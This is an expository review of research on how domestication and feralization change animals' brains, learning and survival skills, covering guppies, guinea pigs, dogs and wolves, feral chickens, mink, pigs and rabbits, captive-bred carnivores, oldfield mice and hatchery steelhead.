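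In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) had male guppies find their way through a maze to a female. The large-brained males learned the route faster. Because the reward was a female rather than food, hunger is a less likely explanation.

The advantage of a larger brain is limited, though. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, taught 96 female fish that food lay under either a red or a yellow disc. Large-brained and small-brained fish learned this equally well. The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. Large-brained fish adjusted faster within each set of trials, but they made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old colour better over the two-day break. Neither group learned that the colours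 would keep switching, which would have let them adjust faster each time, and both got worse as the switches continued.

Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether larger brains help fish survive by putting 800 guppies and a pike cichlid, a predatory fish, in each of six artificial streams. After 13 weeks, about 50% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to males' survival. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier for the predator to see.

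Large-brained guppies also explore more and release less stress hormone, so their advantage may not come from better learning alone. But in domestic mammals, weaker stress responses tend to go with smaller brains. So a calm animal can have a brain that is large or small for its size.

Large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer young. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 fish alone in tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and the small-brained ones 1,274. In captivity, then, a large-brained guppy still has these disadvantages but cannot benefit from avoiding predators. This fits the idea that domestic animals benefit from using less energy on their brains. But the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory of a trade-off between brain and gut size, told National Geographic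 (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies.

### Guinea pigs and cavies in a water maze

Lewejohann, Pickel and colleagues (2010) found in *Wild genius* that guinea pigs learned a spatial task faster than wild cavies, although guinea pigs' brains are about 13% smaller for their body size. The guppy lines differ in brain size by a similar amount, so if brain size mattered as much as it seems to in guppies, the guinea pigs should have learned more slowly.

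Twenty-eight guinea pigs and 26 cavies, all about five weeks old and born to laboratory-reared parents, had to swim to a platform just below the surface of a round pool, using shapes on the wall to find their way. Each animal had ten trials over five days. Both kinds learned to find the platform, but the guinea pigs took shorter routes (*p* < 0.01). They did not clearly reach it sooner (*p* = 0.09), partly because the cavies swam faster.

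Five days later, the researchers removed the platform and let each animal swim for a minute. An animal that remembered where the platform had been should spend more than a quarter of the time in that part of the pool. Lewejohann and colleagues report that guinea pigs of both sexes did so, while the cavies' results were not significant. They suggest that the cavies had found the platform by some method other than remembering its place. However, they report using two-sided tests for this part of the analysis, and the *p*-values match one-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the result for male guinea pigs would be about *p* = 0.07, so only the female guinea pigs clearly remembered the place.

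The guinea pigs' advantage may have come from being calmer. Cavies have a stronger hormonal response to stress, and a frightened animal may learn less about where it is. The pool also gave the guinea pigs a stronger reason to keep moving than a dry maze would have. Lewejohann and colleagues say a dry maze might have given the opposite result, because guinea pigs explore much less than cavies. They quote an observer from 1904 who watched guinea pigs gnaw at a swinging door without pushing it open, and sit down in a corner even when they were very hungry.

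Some of the difference in learning could also be older than domestication, because Albert and colleagues found that guinea pigs and this species of cavy are genetically much further apart than dogs and wolves are.

### How rearing can look like a genetic difference

The effects of upbringing can easily be mistaken for effects of domestication. Lewejohann and colleagues describe a study in which domestic Mongolian gerbils and wild gerbils born in captivity performed similarly in a learning test, while gerbils caught in the wild did worse. If the researchers had tested only domestic and wild-caught gerbils, they might have concluded that domestication had improved learning.

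Laboratory rats have also outperformed wild rats in spatial tests. *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* attributes such results partly to fear, because domestic animals adjust faster to human surroundings and cooperate better with an experimenter. A laboratory test can therefore favour domestic animals even if they are no better at learning. The paper also reports that wild animals do better in more complicated tasks.

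Animals raised the same way can still differ in how much a test frightens or interests them. To find out why one fails, researchers need to vary the test as well as the upbringing.

| Reason for failing | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The animal fails even when it tries as hard as successful animals |
| Lack of persistence | It gives up early even when no one is there |
| Lack of motivation | It does better with a reward it wants more |
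| Reliance on people | It looks to a person for help and does better when left alone |

### Wolves and dogs working alone

The best-known test of dogs' reliance on people gives the animal a problem it cannot solve. Miklósi and colleagues (2003), in *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, trained dogs and wolves to get food from simple devices, then blocked them. The dogs looked back at the person with them, while the wolves generally kept trying. The researchers had socialized the wolves to people about as much as the dogs, so a lack of human contact probably doesn't explain the difference.

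A dog that looks at a person may be sensibly seeking help, particularly when the problem has no solution, or it may have stopped trying. To distinguish these possibilities, Udell (2015), in *When dogs look back*, gave ten wolves, ten pet dogs and ten shelter dogs a food container that they could open, each for up to two minutes at a time. About 80% of the wolves opened it, compared with about 5% of the dogs. Dogs did poorly even when they were alone, so the presence of a person did not fully explain their failure. Encouragement made them try for longer.

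That pattern suggests that many of the dogs could have done more than they did, but their upbringing could be why they didn't. Pet owners often stop dogs from opening bins and boxes, while captive wolves may never have been taught not to. *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task in the absence of humans* (Rao et al., 2018) addressed this by comparing wolves and dogs that people had raised and kept in the same way. The tasks were impossible from the start, and no people were present. The wolves still persisted longer than the dogs.

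This is good evidence that dogs are less persistent than wolves, even apart from any reliance on people in the room. Wolves often have to keep working at a difficult hunt, while a dog living on refuse can usually move on to something easier. Dogs may have become less persistent because their ancestors scavenged, without anyone favouring dogs that depended on people.

Dogs and wolves may also differ in ability. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (Lampe et al., 2017) compared 12 wolves with 14 pack dogs kept under the same conditions and with 12 pet dogs. The animals had to choose the container that held food. Wolves were better at using physical clues, such as the noise of food inside a container. Pack dogs and pet dogs did about equally well, so living in a family did not explain the difference.

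This result is harder to attribute to persistence, because each trial required only a choice. But wolves might have paid more attention to the noise without understanding its cause any better. The samples were also small. Wolves did not do better in every task, as all three groups responded similarly to a person's communicative signals.

### Cooperation and human gestures

Dogs' willingness to work with people does not extend to working with one another. In *Importance of a species' socioecology*, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) gave pairs of similarly raised wolves or dogs a tray of food attached to a rope. To move the tray, each animal had to pull one end of the rope at the same time, because the rope came loose if only one pulled. Without training, five of seven wolf pairs succeeded at least once, compared with one of eight dog pairs.

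The dogs may have understood the task and still failed. Dogs that live in packs often avoid approaching food together, which reduces conflict but makes this test almost impossible. In a later experiment, *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (2019), Range and colleagues paired the animals with people instead. Both species cooperated successfully, though the wolves tended to lead and the dogs to follow.

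Domestication is often said to have improved dogs' ability to read human gestures. In a typical test, a person points to one of two containers and researchers record whether the animal chooses it. The evidence from adult animals is mixed. Lewejohann and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison in which dogs read human signals better than wolves, and a 2008 study in which wolves with daily human contact did better than dogs. Critics of the 2008 study suggested that the wolves had simply been more willing to take part.

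In *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs*, Salomons and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies aged 5 to 18 weeks, because puppies have had less time than adult dogs to learn what pointing means. The wolves had grown up with more human contact than the dogs, but the dogs followed gestures better and made more eye contact. The two groups performed similarly in tests of memory and self-control.

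The wolf puppies had more practice with people than the dog puppies did, so practice cannot explain the dogs' advantage here. A difference in interest or fear could explain it, since the wolf puppies were much less inclined to approach strangers. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues cite the view that dogs have the same mental skills as many other species and become sensitive to human actions by living with people and depending on them. The puppy results suggest that dogs also inherit a readiness to learn from people. Wolves can acquire much of the same skill, but seem to need more favourable conditions.

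The Siberian foxes allow a similar comparison between animals that haven't been separated for as long as dogs and wolves. Lewejohann and colleagues report that foxes bred for tameness used human gestures better than other foxes, but did worse in a control task without social cues. They call the other foxes wild, although those foxes came from farms. Selection for tameness may have shifted the foxes' attention towards people, which helped when the clue came from a person but not when it came from an object.

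### General and specific losses

None of these comparisons shows a general loss of the ability to learn. The most widespread change is in how readily an animal responds to a situation. *Domestication affects the structure, development and stability of biobehavioural profiles* reports that guinea pigs and wild cavies have a similar repertoire of behaviour, as do other domestic animals and their wild relatives. Guinea pigs still fight, for example, but less often, and it takes less to make them friendly. Up to 20 adult guinea pigs can live together in six square metres, whereas wild cavies have home ranges of 200 to 1,000 square metres.

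Such a change can make an animal less independent without removing any skill. A guinea pig that rarely explores will find fewer routes to food, even if it can learn each route as fast as a cavy. Similarly, a dog that leaves a difficult container after a few seconds may fail to open it even if it has the skill to do so.

Other losses seem specific to certain species or tasks. The evidence for weaker causal reasoning, and for poor cooperation in the rope test, comes from dogs. It gives no reason to expect the same losses in sheep or chickens, which have different wild ancestors and were bred for other purposes. Smaller brains don't predict these losses well either. Guinea pigs did better than cavies in the water maze despite having smaller brains, and dogs and wolves performed alike on several tasks even though their brains differ more in size.

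### Gains from breeding and training

Domestication can also enlarge particular parts of the brain. Chickens have a larger cerebellum than red junglefowl. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* reports that the chickens' cerebellum contains more and larger granule cells, the small neurons that fill much of this region. The number of neurons rose in proportion to the size of the cerebellum. Nobody has established what the birds do better as a result.

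*Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* reports that modern breeds have a larger neocortex than village dogs and older breeds, and suggests that this may have happened because breeders of the past 200 years favoured flexible behaviour and cooperation with people. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that domestication always reduces brain size and mental capacity. But a study of dogs alone can't show whether they regained abilities that they had lost earlier. Its link between the cortex and trainability also concerns learning from people, and a highly trainable dog could still give up quickly when it is alone.

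The same Harvard laboratory has since studied the connections between brain regions. FAS Current's *How a little nurture, a little nature shaped your dog’s brain* (2026), from the news site of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes how Mélina Cordeau, Sophie Barton and Erin Hecht scanned 108 dogs using a form of MRI that maps nerve fibres. The left and right sides of the brain differed more in modern breeds, which may reflect specialization for certain tasks. Modern breeds also had a larger version of one pathway whose size predicts how many words a dog knows and can respond to.

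The researchers attribute these differences to breeding for communication with people. But modern and older breeds also tend to live differently, and a dog that hears more speech may develop stronger connections for processing it. Comparing puppies of both kinds raised in similar homes would better test how much of the difference is inherited.

To look for effects of training, the researchers compared working service dogs with "released" dogs, which were bred and socialized for service work but became pets instead. The pathway linked to vocabulary was stronger in the service dogs on the left side of the brain and stronger in the pets on the right. FAS Current presents this as a more targeted effect of training on top of the broad changes from breeding.

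Comparing dogs with similar breeding and early lives rules out many other explanations, but the two groups may have differed before training. Programmes keep the dogs that suit the work, so an unusually attentive puppy is more likely to become a service dog. Scanning the same dogs before and after training would show whether training changed the pathway or the programmes had selected dogs that already had a stronger one.

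## What feral animals regain

Domestic animals that get loose sometimes found populations that live and breed without human care. Feralization is the change such a population then undergoes. Pigs, goats, horses, cats, rabbits, pigeons and chickens have all gone feral, often in several parts of the world. Darwin doubted the reports of many early naturalists that feral animals always revert to the form of their wild ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) concludes from later evidence that feralization is not simply domestication in reverse. Some traits seem to return within decades, while others have not returned after thousands of years.

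### What changes a population after escape

When animals leave human care, predators again kill inattentive young, food runs short and males have to compete for mates. Selection for wild traits can then be strong, but it can act only on the genetic variation that remains. A variant that makes animals wary can spread within a few generations if a few of them still carry it. If domestication eliminated the variant, it can return only through a new mutation or interbreeding with animals that kept it.

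Interbreeding is common. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* notes that it recently made European honeybees in the Americas more defensive of their hives. Gene variants also pass from domestic animals to wild ones. Gering and colleagues give the example of a dog variant for dark coats that has spread through wolves across a continent, perhaps because it helps them survive.

Domestic variants can also be useful in a feral population. Researchers have followed feral Soay sheep on an island since the 1960s. One variant the sheep inherited from domestic sheep gives males smaller horns. Males with a single copy do well because they live longer, which makes up for their disadvantage in competing for females. Linkage can also interfere with selection in these sheep. Dark sheep are larger, and large sheep tend to do better, yet dark coats are becoming rarer. The coat-colour gene lies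 close to other variants that affect size and fitness in opposite ways.

Animals also change during their own lives. A feral pig that has to search for food may stay lean and learn to avoid dogs, even though it has a farm pig's genes. Such changes appear in the first generation born outside, whereas selection takes several generations. Researchers who compare feral animals with domestic ones usually see the combined effect of both.

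### Why the return need not retrace domestication

Tropical storms in the 1980s and 1990s freed domestic chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The chickens bred with a small population of birds, probably red junglefowl, whose ancestors had arrived with Polynesians in about 1200. For *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (2016), Johnsson, Gering and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 23 of the resulting feral birds and looked for stretches of DNA in which the birds were unusually alike, a sign of a selective sweep.

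They found 37 such regions. Eight overlapped regions that showed the same sign in domestic chickens generally, and four more overlapped regions found only in egg-laying or meat breeds. The rest seem to be unique to the feral birds. If selection had simply undone domestication, it should have acted mainly on the regions domestication had changed.

The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. The regions from domestic chickens in general cover less than 1% of the genome, so 37 randomly placed regions would overlap fewer than one of them on average. The feral birds probably inherited some uniform stretches from their domestic ancestors, and some parts of the genome may vary little in any chicken.

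About 25 of the 37 regions looked more like domestic DNA, and only six looked more like junglefowl DNA. Selection in the wild may therefore have favoured some domestic variants over wild ones. For example, junglefowl of both sexes prefer mates with large combs, and domestic chickens have larger combs than junglefowl. One of the feral regions contained or bordered two genes that earlier crosses had linked to comb size. Some, but not all, Kauai birds still carried the versions of *TSHR* and *BCO2* that are nearly universal in domestic chickens, though the population had been feral for only a few decades.

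Johnsson and colleagues had no DNA from the birds that founded the population, so they could not track how any variant spread. Chance, as well as selection, can make a stretch of DNA uniform, and some of the selection could have happened in the island's junglefowl before the storms.

Feral rabbits seem to have reversed more of the genetic changes of domestication. *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations* (2024) reports on the genomes of 297 rabbits from three continents. Variants that had become more common during domestication tended to become rarer again in the wild. The introduced populations had mixed wild and domestic ancestry, so each still had wild variants for selection to favour. The two studies also used different methods. The rabbit study measured whether domestic variants had become somewhat less common, a change that a search for uniform stretches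 of DNA can miss.

A wild trait can return even when the gene that domestication altered does not change back. Farmers selected rice that holds its seeds until harvest, a trait due partly to a change in the gene *sh4*. Gering and colleagues describe weedy rice in the United States that drops its seeds like wild rice but still carries the domestic version of *sh4*. Changes elsewhere in the genome restored the trait, and these changes differ between two groups of weeds. When many genes affect a trait, a population can regain it through whichever of those genes still vary.

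### Feral mink in Poland

Fur farmers have bred American mink since the 1920s. Mink that escaped or were released established wild populations in Europe in the early 1930s and in Poland by the end of the 1970s. More than 40 generations have lived there since.

Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, measured 292 skulls: 35 from wild mink in the United States, 54 from Polish farm mink and 203 from feral Polish mink. All the animals had died in November. The skulls of some closely related species shrink in winter and grow back in spring, so mixing seasons could have distorted the comparison. The researchers measured braincase volume with steel beads, then divided it by the cube of the skull's length to allow for body size. Using the published averages for males, and multiplying the ratio by 1,000 to make it easier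 to read, gives these results:

| Male mink | Skull length | Braincase volume | Volume ÷ length³ × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild | 64.5 mm | 1,115 mm³ | 4.16 |
| Farm | 73.9 mm | 1,275 mm³ | 3.16 |
| Feral | 68.8 mm | 1,272 mm³ | 3.91 |

On these averages, relative volume fell by 24% on the farms, and feral males were still 6% below wild ones. Pohle and colleagues used medians and found a similar fall of 23.4% and a remaining gap of 6.7%. For females, the fall was 29.4% and the remaining gap was 8.2%. Feral mink of both sexes had therefore recovered a little over 70% of the loss.

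Feral male mink had almost the same braincase volume as farm males, but their skulls were 7% shorter. Cubing the length gives a difference of 19%, which accounts for the whole recovery in braincase size relative to skull size. The original loss was also relative, since farm mink had larger braincases than wild mink but their skulls had grown even more.

The absolute volumes look too small. Mink are close relatives of ferrets, and a ferret's cortex alone weighs 3 g, which would not fit into 1.3 cubic centimetres. If the error came from converting beads to volume, it would affect all three groups equally and leave the percentages unchanged.

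A more serious problem is the correction for body size. Dividing by the cube of skull length assumes that braincase size rises in proportion to body size (a slope of 1), which is too steep for animals of one species. Wild males score 14% lower than wild females on this ratio, although neither sex is domesticated. In all three groups, the difference between the sexes fits a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, farm males' braincases are only about 10% smaller than expected for their body size, and feral males' are back to the wild level. With a slope of 0.25, farm males show no loss. The increase from farm to feral mink appears with every slope, but it ranges from about 5% to 24%.

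It is also unclear why the mink's bodies shrank. Natural selection may have favoured smaller mink, or mink may grow less when they hunt for themselves than when farmers feed them generously. Polish farm mink are also an imperfect stand-in for the feral population's ancestors, because many of the founders came from Belarus, Lithuania and Russia. Pohle and colleagues suggest that mink regained their relative brain size because brains in this family are unusually flexible. But they did not examine any brains, so it is unknown whether the regions that had shrunk on the farms recovered.

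### Wild, farmed and feral pigs

*How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* found a different result in pigs. It examined 92 skulls from wild boar hunted in France, wild boar raised in captivity, feral pigs, and domestic pigs from Germany, Corsica and Britain, and corrected for body size using the width of the foramen magnum, the opening at the base of the skull.

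The study's 18% difference between wild boar and domestic pigs excludes the captive boar and the small Corsican pigs. When the researchers pooled all the groups, the difference was 13%. Both figures seem to be differences in volume, uncorrected for body size, so they don't directly contradict the older estimate of 34%, which was corrected.

The statistical evidence for the 18% figure is fairly weak. An overall comparison of the hunted boar and the domestic groups found a significant difference in brain volume (*p* = 0.025), but the differences between the boar and each domestic group were not statistically significant: *p* = 0.15 for the German pigs, 0.07 for the Corsican pigs and 0.74 for the British Berkshires. With only 14 German pigs and six Berkshires, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

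The 18 feral pigs came from Australia's Northern Territory. After up to 200 years in the wild, their brains were still 14% smaller than those of wild boar (*p* < 0.001). The researchers conclude that the brains had shrunk further in the wild, because drought and starvation favoured animals that needed less energy. They had expected a new and demanding environment to favour larger brains.

The data are stronger evidence that the feral pigs' brains did not regain their size than that they shrank further. Their brains did not differ significantly in volume from those of the German pigs (*p* = 0.37) or the Berkshires (*p* = 0.08), and the 14% difference from wild boar is no larger than the 18% difference for domestic pigs. The feral pigs' ancestors also included pigs from China and from the islands of Timor and Kisar. The study had no domestic pigs from Asia, so the founders may already have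 had smaller brains than the European pigs in the comparison.

The captive boar help show whether a feral pig could regain a large brain just by growing up outside. Researchers caught 22 wild boar in France at six months old and kept them until they were about two, 12 in a 3,000-square-metre enclosure and ten in a 100-square-metre stall. Repeated scans showed that brain volume grew by 33%, with no difference between the two groups. Their brains ended up about 6% larger than those of hunted boar, but this difference was not significant.

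Confinement therefore did not stunt the boars' brains, even though much of the growth took place in captivity. This makes it unlikely that freedom alone would enlarge a pig's brain. However, the boars spent their first six months in the wild, and plentiful food may have hidden some effect of confinement.

### Dingoes, island animals and feral rabbits

Other feral populations range from those with no recovery in brain size to those with larger brains than their wild relatives. The results for pigs and sheep below come from the pig study's review of earlier work. Smith, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Brain size/body weight in the dingo (Canis dingo)*, measured 128 free-ranging dingoes, and Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues (2025), in *From wild to domestic and in between*, measured the rabbits.

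| Feral population | Brain or braincase size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Galapagos pigs | 30% smaller for their body size | Wild boar |
| Sardinian pigs | Larger | Wild boar and domestic pigs on the island |
| Mediterranean sheep | Still reduced after thousands of years | Wild sheep |
| Dingoes | Larger than in most breeds, but within the range of dogs | Domestic dogs |
| Rabbits | In between, relative to skull size | Wild and domestic rabbits |

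Mink changed in less than 50 years, while the sheep kept small brains for thousands, so time in the wild does not explain the pattern. An animal can also have a large brain without having regained its old abilities. Pohle and colleagues note that the Sardinian pigs have more densely packed neurons in the part of the brain that handles smell, but lack some of the proteins that give wild boar their keen noses. Interbreeding with wild boar might explain why Sardinian pigs regained what Galapagos pigs did not. However, the proportions of the Galapagos pigs' brain regions did move away from those of domestic pigs.

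Dingoes may never have lost much brain size, although they seem to be the best case for slow recovery because their ancestors reached Australia more than 3,000 years ago. *The Australian dingo* argues that the dingo is not a feral dog, since people in Asia may have tamed its ancestors without controlling their breeding. But its own estimates from skulls put dingo brains close in size to those of modern breeds of similar weight. Even if the dingo's ancestors were domestic, they could have separated from other dogs before dogs' brains had finished shrinking, which happened at some point between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago.

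The European mouflon has a smaller brain than truly wild sheep but a larger one than modern domestic sheep. If it descends from early domestic sheep, it is again unclear whether it regained part of the lost brain size or its ancestors escaped before most of the loss occurred. Gering and colleagues also count Przewalski's horse as feral, citing ancient DNA that links it to horses kept by the Botai people of Central Asia. If they are right, the usual figure for brain loss in horses comes from comparing one domestic lineage with the feral descendants of another.

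Sherratt and colleagues measured 912 rabbit skulls, 732 of them from feral animals. Relative to skull size, feral rabbits had larger braincases than domestic rabbits but smaller ones than wild rabbits. Their skull shape also changed with size in a different way from either group's, so they were not simply halfway back to the wild form. The intermediate braincase size could mean partial recovery, but many feral rabbits have both wild and domestic ancestors, so their braincases might have been intermediate from the start. The feral group even included rabbits that had probably spread within Europe, with or without human help.

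### Fear of people and predators

Fear of people can probably return without genetic change. Dogs that had little contact with people as puppies are more often afraid of strangers, so the young of escaped dogs may avoid people even if they inherit all their parents' tameness. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* describes a comparison of feral and domestic mammals in which friendliness was one of the traits most likely to reverse, apparently because it depends partly on an animal's surroundings.

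Natural selection should also remove inherited tameness. The geneticist Pedro Andrade, who worked on the study of 297 rabbits, told Uppsala University (*From pets to pests*, 2024) that tameness does not help a rabbit survive in the wild, so selection removes the variants linked to it. The genomes show that such variants became rarer, but not how much more fearful the rabbits became. To find out, researchers would have to raise feral and domestic rabbits the same way and test how they respond to a human hand.

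Predator avoidance also seems to recover. According to Gering and colleagues, feral roosters, quail and guppies are more fearful and more alert to possible predators than domestic ones. Feral roosters also avoid new things more. Some of this difference could come from experience, such as seeing a hawk take a chick, and no one has systematically separated what feral animals learn from what they inherit. Researchers could start by hatching feral and domestic eggs in the same incubator.

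The recovery may be incomplete in some species. *The Australian dingo* cites a study that found evidence that feral dogs in Italy kept some domestic behaviour. The dogs remained less observant and less responsive to their surroundings, as if they lived in the safety of a human home. They may have had little reason to change if they still lived near people and met few predators.

### Foraging and breeding without care

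The best evidence that feral animals can feed themselves is that so many survive. Feral rabbits cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, and feral pigs and cats are serious pests too. However, this evidence comes only from successful escapes. Domestic animals that starved soon after getting loose left no population to study, so the success of feral rabbits is weak evidence of how likely an average rabbit from a hutch would be to survive.

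Researchers have rarely tested how feral animals find food, or whether they do it as well as their wild relatives. Australian feral pigs often starve, but this doesn't show that they find food less well than wild boar would, because drought could kill wild boar there too. A fair test would put feral, domestic and wild animals in the same unfamiliar place and measure how much food each finds.

Natural selection on breeding behavior should be especially strong, because an animal that neglects its young leaves no descendants. Modern laying hens have almost stopped incubating their eggs, which farmers prefer because a hen that sits on eggs stops laying new ones. On Kauai, a feral hen has to incubate her eggs to have chicks. One of the uniform regions in the feral birds' genomes contains *SEMA3A*, a gene whose activity was associated with brooding in a laboratory cross between junglefowl and laying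 hens.

In that cross, researchers removed each hen's eggs daily for two weeks, then left new eggs in place for another two. A broody hen stops laying once she has enough eggs to sit on, so a larger drop in laying indicated stronger brooding. The feral birds' DNA in this region resembled that of junglefowl or meat breeds more than that of laying hens, which fits selection against the laying hens' version. But the researchers measured the gene's activity in bone, not the brain, and did not test brooding in the Kauai birds.

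Dingoes breed once a year, whereas most domestic dogs can breed in any season. Male dingoes' testes grow and shrink with the season even in captivity. Dingo-dog hybrids show no clear seasonal pattern. The cycle therefore seems to be largely inherited, although drought delayed breeding in central Australia by two months. If the dingo's ancestors were never fully domesticated, dingoes may have kept this cycle from wolves rather than regained it. Street dogs in the Indian city of Jaipur also breed seasonally, even though they live among people.

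## Lost survival skills in captive-bred animals released to the wild

Feral populations come only from escapes that succeeded, but conservation biologists release known numbers of animals and track what happens to them. Many captive-bred animals fail at things their wild relatives do easily, even though nobody bred them for tameness.

Lost survival skills have three likely causes. An animal raised in a cage may never have learned to hunt or hide. A population may have lost a tradition, a skill that the young copy from adults, because no adult with the skill remains. Or the animals may have inherited less of the ability, either because selection for it weakened in captivity or because captivity favoured other traits. An animal might still learn a missing skill in its lifetime, and a population can regain a tradition if someone provides a teacher, but reversing an inherited change takes generations.

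### Survival after release

A 2008 review by Jule, Leaver and Lea, which Jule summarises in *Revisiting the effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores*, found that about 32% of captive-born carnivores survived release, compared with 53% of relocated wild-caught ones. At those rates, a project would need to release about 166 captive-born animals to get as many survivors as from 100 wild-caught ones. The review covered 45 projects and more than 2,000 animals of 17 species, according to Discover's *Recall of the Wild*.

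*Captive carnivores not up to wild living* (2008) reports that human activities caused most of the deaths among the released carnivores. Jule told Owen (2008), in *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released*, that poor hunting skills and a lack of fear of humans were to blame. But a car can also kill a wolf that fears people, so the number of deaths caused by people is only a rough guide to how tame the animals were.

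The two groups differed in more than upbringing. A wild-caught adult has already survived its first months, when many young animals die, whereas keepers protect captive-born animals through the same period. Some of the gap in survival may therefore exist because the weakest wild animals had died before they could be caught. The projects also involved different species and places.

Captive birth is not always a handicap. Conservation Evidence, which summarises research on conservation measures, lists lower survival among captive-bred swift foxes and European otters. But in Italy, captive-born Apennine chamois, a mountain goat-antelope, reproduced in similar numbers to wild-caught ones after release. The difference might be that grazing animals don't have to learn to catch prey.

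Golden lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil's Atlantic forest, provide some of the best evidence that upbringing affects survival skills. Biologists began releasing zoo-born tamarins there in 1984. Many had trouble moving along thin, swaying branches and finding food, because they had grown up with fixed perches and food served in bowls. Their forest-born young were better at both. Parents and young share most of their genetic variants, so the parents' difficulties must have come largely from lack of practice.

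### Oldfield mice and variable responses to predators

Elsbeth McPhee looked for changes that build up over generations in captive oldfield mice. She compared wild-caught mice with mice from populations that had spent 2, 14 and 35 generations in captivity. The ancestors of all four groups came from the same Florida forest. Mice with a longer captive history were less likely to take cover after seeing a predator, and their responses varied more from mouse to mouse.

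The trend continued among the three captive populations, so being born in a cage can't explain all of it. But there was only one population for each length of captivity, so chance differences between populations could have contributed. In another test, of how mice explored an unfamiliar enclosure, only the population with 35 generations in captivity differed from the others.

In *Increased Behavioral Variation and the Calculation of Release Numbers for Reintroduction Programs*, Silverman and McPhee (2004) attribute the extra variation in captive animals' behavior to relaxed selection. A caged mouse can survive even if it hides too briefly to escape a predator in the wild, or too long to find enough food there.

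More variation can lower survival even if the average mouse behaves exactly as before. Suppose that hiding times follow a bell curve, and that only mice within two standard deviations of the wild average survive. That includes 95% of wild mice. If captivity makes the spread 50% wider, the same limits include only 82% of captive mice. Silverman and McPhee call the number of captive animals needed to replace a given number of wild ones the release ratio. With these invented figures, it would be

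0.95 ÷ 0.82 = 1.16,

so biologists would have to release about 116 captive mice in place of 100 wild ones.

### Separating genes from rearing in steelhead trout

The best evidence of how much captivity affects breeding in the wild comes from steelhead, rainbow trout that spend part of their lives at sea. Hatchery staff at the Hood River in Oregon catch adults returning from the ocean, breed them and raise the young for about a year before releasing them. The survivors return from the sea and breed in the river alongside wild fish.

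Biologists took tissue samples from the returning adults and used DNA to match them with their offspring in the next generation. From these family records they could calculate

relative reproductive success = average offspring per hatchery fish ÷ average offspring per wild fish.

*On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014) combined 51 estimates of reproductive success from six studies of four salmon and trout species. On average, hatchery fish had half as many offspring as wild fish. The hatcheries had used local fish, including many wild ones in most cases, so a long history of captive breeding can't be the whole explanation.

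This comparison still mixes the effects of genes and upbringing. *Genetic Effects of Captive Breeding Cause a Rapid, Cumulative Fitness Decline in the Wild* (Araki, Cooper and Blouin, 2007) separated them by comparing hatchery fish with one another. In about a third of the Hood River crosses, both parents were wild. The rest paired a wild fish with one raised in the hatchery, according to CBFish, a database of fish projects in the Columbia River basin. Staff raised the young from both kinds of cross together, so any difference between the two groups should come from their parents.

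| Hood River fish | Offspring, as a share of the comparison group's | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchery-reared, two wild parents | About 85% | Wild fish |
| Hatchery-reared, one hatchery parent | 55–60% | Hatchery-reared, two wild parents |
| Wild-born, one hatchery parent | 87% | Wild-born, two wild parents |
| Wild-born, two hatchery parents | 37% | Wild-born, two wild parents |
| Old hatchery stocks | 10–30% | Wild fish |

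The 2007 paper estimates that fish lose about 40% of their breeding success in the wild with each generation in captivity. At that rate, 36% of the original success would remain after two generations (0.6² = 0.36) and less than 1% after ten. Old hatchery stocks still retain 10–30%, so the decline probably slows.

The figures for wild-born fish come from a follow-up study, *Carry-over effect of captive breeding reduces reproductive fitness of wild-born descendants* (Araki, Cooper and Blouin, 2009). Although these fish had never lived in a hatchery, those with two hatchery parents had only 37% as many offspring as those with two wild parents. Fish with one hatchery parent had 87% as many, according to Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool*. If each hatchery parent independently reduced success by 13%, fish with two would have had 76% as many (0.87²). Either two hatchery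 parents do disproportionate harm, or these estimates are imprecise.

### Results from other rivers

Biologists have largely repeated the Hood River result in steelhead from the Wenatchee River in Washington State. According to *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*, hatchery females with two wild parents had about as many offspring as wild females, while those with one hatchery parent had about half as many. The difference was smaller in males.

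Hatchery ancestry made no significant difference for Chinook salmon in the same river or coho salmon in Oregon's Umpqua River. Hatchery-reared fish of both species still had fewer offspring than wild fish, so upbringing may matter more than ancestry for them. For example, hatchery-reared Chinook tended to breed further downstream, where fish of either origin did worse, and the males often returned from the sea younger.

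Small samples can hide a loss, though. Christie and colleagues simulated a river in which hatchery fish had 80% of the reproductive success of wild fish. With only 50 returning fish, 95% of the estimates for a single year fell between 50% and 130%. The range was this wide because most fish leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many.

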